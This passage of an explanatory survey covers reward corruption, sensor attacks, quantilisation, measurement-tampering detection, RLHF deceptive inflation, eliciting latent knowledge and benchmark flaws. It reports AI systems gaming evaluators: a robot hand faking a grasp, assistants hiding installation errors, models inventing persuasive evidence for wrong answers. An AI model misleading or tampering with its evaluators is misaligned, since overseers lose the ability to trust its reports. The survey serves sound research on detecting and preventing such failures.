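Suppose ten risky states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. An agent that wants true reward visits them all and settles in the one it thinks is best, say the one that scores 1. But the true rewards of the top and bottom states could be swapped, so that the state scoring 1 is worth 0.1 and the state scoring 0.1 is worth 1. Only those two states would be corrupt, and the agent would see the same scores as before, so it would stay where it is and have a regret of 0.9 per step forever. With n risky states, the regret is 1 − 1/n. Distrusting the top score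 doesn't help, because if the agent settles in the state that scores 0.7 instead, that state could be the one worth 0.1.

This is a worst case, and an agent with accurate prior beliefs about corruption would do well on average. But an agent can't learn those beliefs from its scores.

### Feedback about a different state

The agent in these examples learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to contradict an inflated score. *Decoupled feedback* provides such evidence by letting an agent in state s receive an evaluation R̂_s(s′) of another state s′. For instance, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is a good idea. The corruption depends on where the robot is when it gets the answer, so a short circuit in the shower doesn't affect what it hears in the kitchen.

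A two-state example shows the difference this makes. Each state has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. In the table, (0, 1) means that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1, and a dash means no feedback.

| Type of feedback | Received in state 1 | Received in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
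| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the true rewards are (0, 1) if neither state is corrupt, (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, and (1, 1) if state 1 is corrupt. The agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, any rewards other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent knows the true rewards are (0, 1).

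The agent was lucky that the two evaluations agreed. If it had received (0, 1) in state 1 and (0, 0) in state 2, it would know that one state was corrupt but not which. Evaluations from a third state would let it tell. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can receive an evaluation of each one from a safe state, or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q evaluations are wrong and at least q + 1 are right. The right ones all agree, so the majority is right. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero.

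An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns about each state only while in that state, so it meets this condition only if nothing is corrupt. An agent that learns by watching a person does a little better, because the person's choices also reveal the value of nearby states. But in one of the paper's examples, the agent misreads a person's action in one state, concludes that the person wants to be there, and finds no evidence in other states to correct the mistake. The paper considers stories and human evaluation more promising, because stories can describe almost any state from almost anywhere, and people can evaluate recorded behaviour in a secure laboratory.

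The theorem deals with errors that depend on the agent's location. If a person wrongly believes that showers are good for robots, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room.

### Sensors under attack

Control theory has a matching result for sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, consider a linear system with p sensors, where an attacker can add any values to the readings of up to s sensors. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, and the designers know s but not which sensors those are. A system is *s-sparse observable* if it stays observable after the removal of any s sensors. They prove that the readings determine the state if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

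The number 2s arises because the same readings can fit two different states, x if one group of s sensors is faulty and x′ if another group of s is faulty. The sensors outside both groups are sound in either case, so they would give the same readings in x as in x′. The system is therefore unobservable without those 2s sensors. Conversely, if removing some set of 2s sensors makes the system unobservable, an attacker who controls half of that set can create this ambiguity. Once the attacker controls half of all the sensors, removing 2s leaves none, and recovery is impossible.

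In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) give an earlier form of the condition. Any two starting states must produce different readings on more than twice as many sensors as the attacker controls. They also show that a controller can't avoid the problem by acting without a good estimate, because if some control rule keeps the system stable despite the attacks, the state can also be estimated despite them. They point out that prior knowledge, such as knowing that the state can never be negative, could relax the condition.

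Three sensors are not always enough to correct one fault. In the earlier two-tank example, half of tank 1 flows into tank 2 at each step, and tank 2 keeps everything. Suppose sensors A and B are on tank 2 and sensor C is on tank 1. A reads 4 and then 6, B reads 5 and then 7, and C reads 4 and then 2. A and B both show tank 2 gaining 2 units, which fits C's readings. Either A or B could be wrong by 1 unit, and C's readings don't show which, because the level of tank 1 doesn't depend on the level of tank 2. Removing A and B would leave tank 2 unobservable, so the system fails the test for s = 1. It would pass if all three sensors were on tank 2.

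The observer in this example at least knows that something is wrong. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) explain the difference between detecting and correcting an attack by comparing sensors to an error-correcting code. Let θ be the largest number of sensors that a system can lose, whichever ones they are, and remain observable. Any two states then produce different records on at least θ + 1 sensors. An attacker who controls θ sensors or fewer can't turn one state's record into another's, so the observer can detect the attack. To correct the attack, the observer must also identify which state the altered record came from, and this requires that the attacker control fewer than (θ + 1)/2 sensors.

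Their example has five sensors, two of them attacked, and θ = 3. Sensor 1 gives the same readings in either of two states, sensors 2 and 3 fit the first state, and sensors 4 and 5 fit the second. The observer can detect the attack but can't determine which of the two states is the true one.

Detection gets harder with noise, because even sound sensors no longer agree exactly. Mishra and colleagues run a separate Kalman filter on each group of sensors that might be sound, and check over a long period whether the group's readings fit that filter's estimate. In a simulation with 20 state variables, five sensors and two attacks, only the sound group passed the check, out of ten possible groups of three. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of sensors, and there are 3,003 ways to choose ten sound sensors out of 15, although a logic-based search took about a tenth of the time needed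 to check every group.

### A claim to recover from more than half

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, claims that a system's state can be recovered even when most of its sensors are under attack. In one example, four of six sensors are attacked, and each sensor alone supplies enough readings to determine all four state variables. Liu calculates one estimate from each sensor. The two sound sensors give the same estimate and the attacked ones give four different estimates, so Liu picks the one that appears twice.

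This works because the four attacks were unrelated. An attacker who made two of the four attacked sensors fit the same false state would create a tie, and one who made all four fit it would outvote the sound sensors by four to two. Liu gives the exact conditions for such an attack and argues that it is very hard because the attacker would need to know the system's equations and coordinate the false readings. That may be true of some attackers, but Mishra and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system and has unlimited computing power, and the limit of one half holds against that attacker.

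The paper's other results don't remove this assumption. Its first theorem requires only s-sparse observability, but proves only that the true state is on a list of candidates. Liu accepts that nobody can identify the true state if it appears on the list just once. A second method discards candidates that don't follow the system's equations over time, but an attacker could simulate a false state that follows them. The paper also gives a condition that guarantees recovery whatever the attacker does. It can't hold once half the sensors are under attack, because there are then at least as many groups of only attacked sensors as groups of only sound ones.

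The earlier proofs already assume that the attacked sensors stay the same over time, which is the reason Liu gives for calling their limit too strict. The observer still doesn't know which sensors are attacked, so attacks on different sensors could explain the same readings.

The method is more convincing for accidental faults. Sensors that fail independently seldom give the same wrong estimate, so matching estimates can be good evidence even when they come from a minority of the sensors.

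### Faults with a common cause

The weakest part of the case for redundancy is often the assumption that sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, two or more fail together about 3 times in 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, the figure rises to about 12 in 10,000. With seven sensors, independent failures almost never disable four or more at once, but the shared cause still disables all seven 10 times in 10,000. Adding sensors of the same kind doesn't reduce this risk, just as taking more pictures didn't reveal the dirt in the cleaning robot's blind spot.

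The Boeing 737 MAX had redundancy available but did not use it. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight-control program MCAS pushed the nose down when this angle seemed too high, but it used only one of the sensors on each flight. False readings from the sensor in use made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

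Two sensors are enough to detect a fault in one of them but not to correct it. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This is a good remedy only because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A program that had to keep running would need a third source to determine which sensor was right.

The third source should also fail for different reasons. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, after water froze inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors. Workers had rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier without protecting the sensors. If two sensors freeze at similar angles, a majority vote will reject the one that still works. An angle estimate from other instruments, such as those measuring speed and acceleration, would be less exposed to frozen water.

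### A system that acts on every channel

An optimiser may in effect target the sensors that matter most, unlike an accidental fault such as icing. An agent that tries many strategies and repeats whatever scores well will tend to find the strategies that mislead the most channels. Even if only one in five evaluators was unreliable before training, training can produce a style of answer that misleads all five. Designers can then no longer establish the limit q in advance.

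Redundancy can still discourage tampering if fooling each channel takes separate effort. In the apricot example, a real apricot took 3 units of effort and a wax one took 1. Suppose the designers add checks by weight, smell and so on, each check takes 1 unit to fool, and the agent gets its reward if most checks pass. With three checks, the agent has to fool two, so faking still takes less effort than finding a real apricot. With five, it has to fool three, which takes the same effort as finding a real one. With seven, it has to fool four, so finding a real apricot takes less effort.

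But if 2 units of effort were enough for the agent to alter the program that counts the votes, faking would be easier however many checks there were. The same is true if a single trick fools every check. The number of channels matters less than whether adding more makes the whole set harder to corrupt.

The theorems don't cover corruption that the agent can influence. Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function never changes, and they list this case as an open problem, with Ring and Orseau's delusion box as their example. They also leave open what happens if the signal the agent uses to identify its state can be corrupt. Their condition about safe states suggests a better design than their condition about majorities, because the agent can learn the true reward from one channel it cannot affect, but not from any number of channels if it can corrupt them all.

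### Choosing at random among high scores

If no trustworthy channel is available, designers can limit how hard the agent searches for a high score. Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation* for this purpose in 2016. A quantiliser chooses at random from options that all score well, instead of taking the one with the highest score.

In Taylor's version, the options come from a distribution of ordinary behaviour. A quantiliser that chooses at random from the best 1% of that distribution makes any option at most 100 times as likely as before. If ordinary behaviour includes tampering once in a million choices, the quantiliser tampers at most once in 10,000.

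Everitt and colleagues analyse a version that visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose there are N states and at most q are corrupt. If high true rewards are common, as in their earlier assumption, at least about (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold. At worst, q of these are worth nothing and the rest are worth δ, so the average true reward is at least

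δ × (1 − q ÷ [(1 − δ)N]).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(q/N))². With N = 1,000 states and q = 1 corrupt state, the threshold is about 0.97 and about 32 states pass it. The agent has about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt state, and its regret is at most about 0.06. An agent that always picks the state with the top score could have a regret close to 1 in the same world.

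The agent has to choose at random between states rather than between actions. If 99 out of 100 actions lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks randomly among high-scoring actions will usually end up there. Ordinary ways of adding randomness to reinforcement learning fail for this reason.

The paper's test used a grid of 25 cells. One cell had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal cells had a true reward of 0.9. Empty cells were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps. Softmax is a standard variant of Q-learning that chooses more randomly.

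| Goal cells | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Quantilisation did much better than either standard method when there were several goal cells. With one goal cell, however, all three quantilisers scored below the 0.45 that an even choice between the goal and the corrupt cell would have given. The quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8, the theoretical best for one corrupt cell in 25, did worst. The theorem's guarantee of 0.64 doesn't apply because it requires at least five cells above that threshold, and there were only two. Outcomes also varied widely between runs because an agent that picked the corrupt cell stayed on it.

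Everitt and colleagues suggest that quantilisation might work well for the boat, because circling scored only about 20% more than winning. An agent willing to give up that 20% could choose from many winning strategies. An agent that hijacks its reward channel might gain much more than 20%, so the threshold would have to be lower. The general version of their quantiliser also has to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

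### Detecting false agreement

If tampering has made every measurement agree, comparing them won't reveal the tampering. A system that predicts the measurements may still contain information about why they agree. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this information can distinguish a good outcome from a faked one.

They built four sets of text examples, each with several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In one set, a short computer program starts with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then take actions that may remove the diamond, replace it or interfere with the checks. Three measurements test the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. When all three are positive, the example is a *real positive* if the diamond is still there and a *fake positive* if it is gone. For example, the robber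 might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault always report a diamond's shine and description.

The training data include a trusted set, in which tampering never happens and the measurements are always right, like the trusted feedback from a safe state. The rest are untrusted, and the detector isn't told which positives are fake. The vault data have 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake. Another set has 3,825 stories, only 11% of them trusted, about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor instead.

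In the trusted set, the diamond is there exactly when all three checks are positive. A detector trained on that set could learn to detect either condition, but only detecting the diamond is useful on the untrusted data. Roger and colleagues score a detector by how often it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, which gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did not reach the best possible performance.

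This is only modest evidence that detection is possible, because people wrote the tampering into the data by hand. A system trained to avoid detection might find kinds of tampering that leave fewer traces. Using the detector's score as a reward would encourage this, because the detector would then be another channel to fool.

The trusted set may also contain unnoticed tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a similar weakness in detectors for image classifiers that an attacker has trained to misbehave when a hidden pattern appears. Without contamination, the three detectors scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the same kind of scale. They tolerated some contamination, but their scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the pattern they were supposed to find. Images with a different attacker's pattern made almost no difference.

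## Evaluators who see less than the system they judge

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an attempt to train a simulated robot to grasp a ball. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one in each pair. A program worked out a reward function that explained their choices, and the robot learned to maximise it. The robot put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

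The camera worked, and the evaluators judged sensibly given what it showed. The researchers could solve the problem only because someone had noticed the trick. They added thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

### Rewarding what looks good

This training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), later became a standard step in building language models. Most theory about it assumes that evaluators see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when evaluators don't see everything that matters.

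In their model the system sees the full state at every step, while the evaluator sees only observations. Let s be a whole run, meaning a sequence of states, and let G(s) be its return, the total true reward. An evaluator who sees observations o gives each possible run a probability B(s | o), and so expects a return of

V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s).

Given two sets of observations, the evaluator prefers o to o′ with probability

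1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β[V(o) − V(o′)])),

where β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses. With β = 1 and a difference of 2, the evaluator picks the better-looking run 88% of the time.

Suppose each run s always produces the same observations, O(s). With enough comparisons, a training program can recover V, the value the evaluator assigns to observations, up to an added constant. But standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw the run itself, so it scores the run as V(O(s)) instead of its actual value, G(s). The policy it favours maximises J_obs, the average of V(O(s)), when the designers wanted it to maximise J, the average of G(s). Training therefore rewards whatever looks best to the evaluator. The same is true of direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

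The two averages are equal if the evaluator knows the system's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its consequences. Such a person could give correct feedback without observing anything. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. They also think their formula for how people choose is generous, and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

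An evaluator can be wrong about a run in either direction. The *overestimation error* of a run is V(O(s)) − G(s) if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the *underestimation error* is G(s) − V(O(s)) if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these errors under a given policy. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: E⁺ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs. The system looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
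- *Overjustification*: E⁻ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J. The system corrects a low opinion of its work, but the work suffers.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed but the project goes worse.

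The main theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observations. If a policy π is optimal by J_obs but not by J, and a policy π* is optimal by J but not by J_obs, then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π*.

The theorem follows from the identity J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻, which holds for any policy. Since π has a higher J_obs than π* and a lower J, its E⁺ − E⁻ must also be higher. So either E⁺ is higher than under π*, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which together with the lower J is overjustification. The theorem classifies the ways standard training can go wrong but doesn't imply that the loss is large. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

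### A hidden installation error

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an assistant that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. Installing a graphics card's drivers earns a reward of 1. The assistant can then stop, or try to install CUDA, which needs those drivers. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. It can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt doesn't show in the log. A hidden failure subtracts a further r, because people dislike having failures hidden from them.

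A log that mentions only the drivers is then ambiguous. The assistant may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or may have hidden a failure, for a return of −4 − r. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of h, the log looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). A visible failure is worth −4. Hiding errors therefore pays whenever 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or

h < 5 ÷ (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log hides a failure will still, on average, prefer that log to an accurate error message.

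The table uses r = 1 and two of the settings that Lang and colleagues tested. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and h is 0.5. In the second, it installs one time in ten and h is 0.9.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True return, first setting | Apparent return, first setting | True return, second setting | Apparent return, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
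| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, training favours hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the assistant should stop instead of trying CUDA. But the suspicious evaluator mistakes stopping for a hidden failure, so training favours a visible attempt that will probably fail, which is called overjustification.

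Suspicion alone is therefore a poor remedy. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, the best policy is to stop, but standard training does not lead to that policy for any value of h. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because it leaves the same log when the installation fails and a much better one when it succeeds.

A second example concerns installing NumPy, a package whose installer normally reports only errors. The assistant can make it report everything, but the user dislikes the clutter, so the best policy is to install quietly. Training never selects that policy, because skipping the installation leaves the same log as a quiet success and avoids the risk of a visible error. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for clutter, training selects skipping if the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, and installing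 with full output if the evaluator thinks the chance is lower.

### Differences that no comparison reveals

Standard training causes part of the problem by wrongly assuming that the evaluator saw everything. If the designers know B, the evaluator's beliefs, and account for them, unlimited comparisons reveal V, the return the evaluator expects, for every set of observations, up to a constant. But several different return functions may lead to the same V.

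We can treat B as a matrix that converts a list of returns G into a list of apparent returns BG. If BG′ = 0, adding G′ to the true return function changes none of the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine G up to an added constant and any G′ that satisfies BG′ = 0 and is a sum of rewards for individual states. They call the set of these G′ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine every difference in return. Otherwise, no learning method can distinguish the true return function from the alternatives without further assumptions, as with indistinguishable worlds.

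In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values. If the evaluator considers the outcomes equally likely and both are really worth 10, a reward function that gives 30 to success with errors suppressed and −10 to success without suppression would produce exactly the same choices. A system that happened to learn this function would hide its errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

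The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the evaluator can't tell a quiet success from a skipped installation. Comparing a visible failure with doing nothing shows the penalty for failure. Comparing that failure with a run where Python installs but NumPy visibly fails shows the value of installing Python alone. The value of a quiet success can then be worked out from how the evaluator rates the silent log.

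Lang and colleagues tested this in four settings, two for each example, with a simulated evaluator and exact choice probabilities. Standard training missed the best policy in all four, while training that used the evaluator's true beliefs found it in three. It failed in the first setting in the table, where the assistant still hid errors because of the ambiguity. The theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in the second setting too, and the researchers attribute the success there to luck. The two NumPy results are therefore better evidence for the method, though they come from a tiny world in which the evaluator's beliefs were known by construction.

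### How far the assumptions hold

Nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But in their model, the evaluator assigns a probability to every possible run, and they accept that people don't think this way about complex tasks. Different evaluators would also need different models.

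The model also keeps the evaluator's beliefs fixed during training. A person who discovers one hidden failure will probably interpret the next silent log differently. In the CUDA example with r = 1, hiding no longer benefits the system once h passes 83%, so an evaluator who learns could end the deception, but only if someone first discovers a failure. If CUDA rarely installs, the evaluator's new suspicion instead leads to pointless visible attempts to install it.

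A more serious limitation for language models is that observations depend only on the state of the world, not directly on the system's actions. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages someone's investments and reports that they are growing when they are actually shrinking. If a system can write any report regardless of what happened, training favours the best-looking report, and the quality of the work affects the score only if the evaluator can check it.

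### Evaluators with three minutes

An evaluator may have all the relevant evidence and still lack the time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks whose correct answers they knew. In the first, a language model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases.

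For the questions, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbots' replies. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which, for 250 questions or problems in each task.

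| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the evaluators had not become careless. Trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded correct answers, accuracy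 improved and the models misled people far less often.

This looks like deceptive inflation with real human evaluators, but a later review casts doubt on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The evaluators' mistakes may still fairly measure how persuasive those particular models were, but the original study is now weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF produces. It also didn't vary the time limit, so it can't show how much more time would have helped the evaluators.

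### Crediting what the evaluator believed

A model of an evaluator therefore has to cover what people fail to work out as well as what they can't see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, do this by describing beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether the ball is in the robot's grip, instead of whole sequences of states. Each run ξ has a list of true feature strengths, λ(ξ). Each observation o leads the evaluator to believe in a possibly different list, ε(o). If R gives the value of each feature, then

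true return = λ(ξ) · R and evaluator's rating = ε(o) · R.

Suppose the features are "ball grasped" and "table damaged". The evaluator rates one clip 5, believing it shows a grasp without damage, and another 2, believing it shows a grasp with damage. A grasp is then worth 5 and damage −3. If the hand in the first clip was only in front of the ball, the designers should still credit the 5 to grasping, because that is what the evaluator thought they saw, and give the actual run a return of zero.

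Lang and Forré prove that this recovers the true return of every run if each λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε(o). They call such a belief model *complete*. If the camera never shows the table, no belief includes damage, so nobody can infer the value of damage from the ratings. Prior knowledge about R can sometimes supply the missing value, for example if the designers know that two features must have the same value.

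The designers still need to know the evaluator's features, the evaluator's beliefs and the true feature strengths of each run. Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the model of the evaluator be exact. A substitute model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. The second condition holds when a linear map takes the substitute's features to the evaluator's and agrees with the evaluator's beliefs about each observation.

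They propose taking the substitute's features from inside a large pretrained network, where researchers have already found components that people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary, and they report no experiment. A larger set of features is more likely to include the evaluator's, but it also means inferring more values from the same ratings. Someone must still find out whether the network's feature for "ball grasped" tracks the grasp or only the appearance of one, which is a form of the pointers problem.

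### When a helpful assistant hides something

The systems described so far mislead evaluators because training rewards behaviour that looks good. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it helps would ever hide information. In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. In the partially observable version, each sees only part of the world.

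An action *interferes with observations* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects and immediate reward but would have given the person more information. One observation is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if the second is a garbling of the first.

In the simplest case, the assistant reveals its errors. Suppose it tries to install CUDA, which succeeds half the time, on a machine where logging is off. The person can then run an experiment that gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the person should not run it. With a log, the person can run it only when the install succeeds, which gains 0.5 on average over all installs. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas the RLHF assistant suppressed its errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs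 to interfere with what the person observes if it has no information that the person lacks and the person responds optimally to its policy.

The researchers find three reasons for interference in other cases. One is that the assistant may know something it can't say. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software. The assistant can delete the incompatible versions so that the person picks one that works. The deletions hide what is available, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shorter list which versions are compatible. This isn't interference when the policy is judged as a whole, and the researchers prove that there is always a best pair of policies that avoids interference in that wider sense.

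An assistant may also hide information to learn what a person wants. Suppose a person cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and slightly about the brand. If both machines on offer have ordinary processors, the person's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. If the assistant will later have to choose between the two types, it can learn more by making one machine look as if it has graphics processors. This misleads the person, and it is unnecessary if they can state their preference directly.

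Human error is another reason. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, leaving readers to expect a value of 4 from it. If people choose by the same formula as Lang's evaluator, with β = 1, they pick the better setting 98% of the time after reading the summary and gain 3.93 on average. After reading the manual they gain only 3.86, because they often choose wrongly when the difference is 1. This result depends on the formula, under which people make more mistakes when the difference in expected value is smaller.

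A simple rule that assistants must never hide anything would forbid the useful filtering in these examples. But the examples assume an assistant that already shares the person's goals. A person looking at a shortened list can't tell whether the assistant removed the useless options or the ones that would have exposed its mistakes. In theory, letting the assistant explain what it left out removes the first reason for interference, but Emmons and colleagues caution that explanations take time and that people may misunderstand them.

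### Asking the system what it knows

An explanation helps only if it is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the problem of getting true explanations. Its example is a vault with a diamond on a pedestal and a camera trained on it. A large network, the *predictor*, predicts what the camera will show after a proposed series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a false image in front of the lens. Predicting that image requires modelling the tampering, so the predictor may represent the theft internally, but it outputs only a picture of a safe diamond.

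ARC therefore adds a *reporter*, a second program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on scenes they understand well enough to know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in that training:

- The *direct translator* works out what the predictor represents about the diamond and reports it.
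- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer in every scene that people understand, so collecting more of those scenes can't tell them apart. When the tampering is too clever for people to recognise, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel a few scenes, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

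ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea for making training prefer the direct translator, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Different realities can look the same on camera, and the human simulator gives one answer for all of them, while the direct translator can give several. But a reporter could also get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It would pick a possible world that fits the video, with the probability a person would give it, and answer as if that world were real. Its answers would vary without carrying any information about whether the thief came.

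By ARC's standard, a strategy fails if anyone can describe a plausible case where the trained model gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question despite knowing better. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC reported that it had such a case for every training strategy it had thought of, though these cases might never arise in practice. In one round of the competition that followed, ARC evaluated proposals from 25 people, 30 in all, and awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000 for promising ideas rather than for a solution. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024, and as of 2026 no published training method appears to guarantee a direct translator.

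Methods without a guarantee may still be useful. The measurement-tampering benchmarks test a version of the vault problem in text, and detectors outperformed simple baselines on them. Another approach is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. When researchers deliberately trained a model to write faulty programs, one probe detected them with a score of 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tried it on programs from the model they had trained.

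That failure has two possible explanations. The model may have represented the fault in a way the probe missed, which would be a failure to elicit knowledge. Or it may not have represented the fault at all, since it was a fairly small model working on difficult problems. In that case, even a perfect reporter could not have warned the evaluators, and they would have needed more time or better tests.

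## How language models are scored, and what each signal misses

Developers score language models mainly through automatic tests, user ratings and evaluations by other models. They often use the same kinds of signal to train a model and to decide whether to release it. A model that works as an *agent*, using software tools to carry out a task in a series of actions, also depends on the tools' outputs for feedback on whether each action worked.

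### What a test suite checks

An automatic test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It can't detect mistakes on other inputs, code that is hard to maintain, or answers the model copied from memory.

SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks (a *benchmark*), dates from 2023. Each task comes from a problem that developers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. Its solution must pass the tests for the original fix and tests that check whether everything else still works. In 2024 experts reviewed 1,699 of the tasks for OpenAI, which kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

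OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one task's tests covered three problems when its description mentioned only one.

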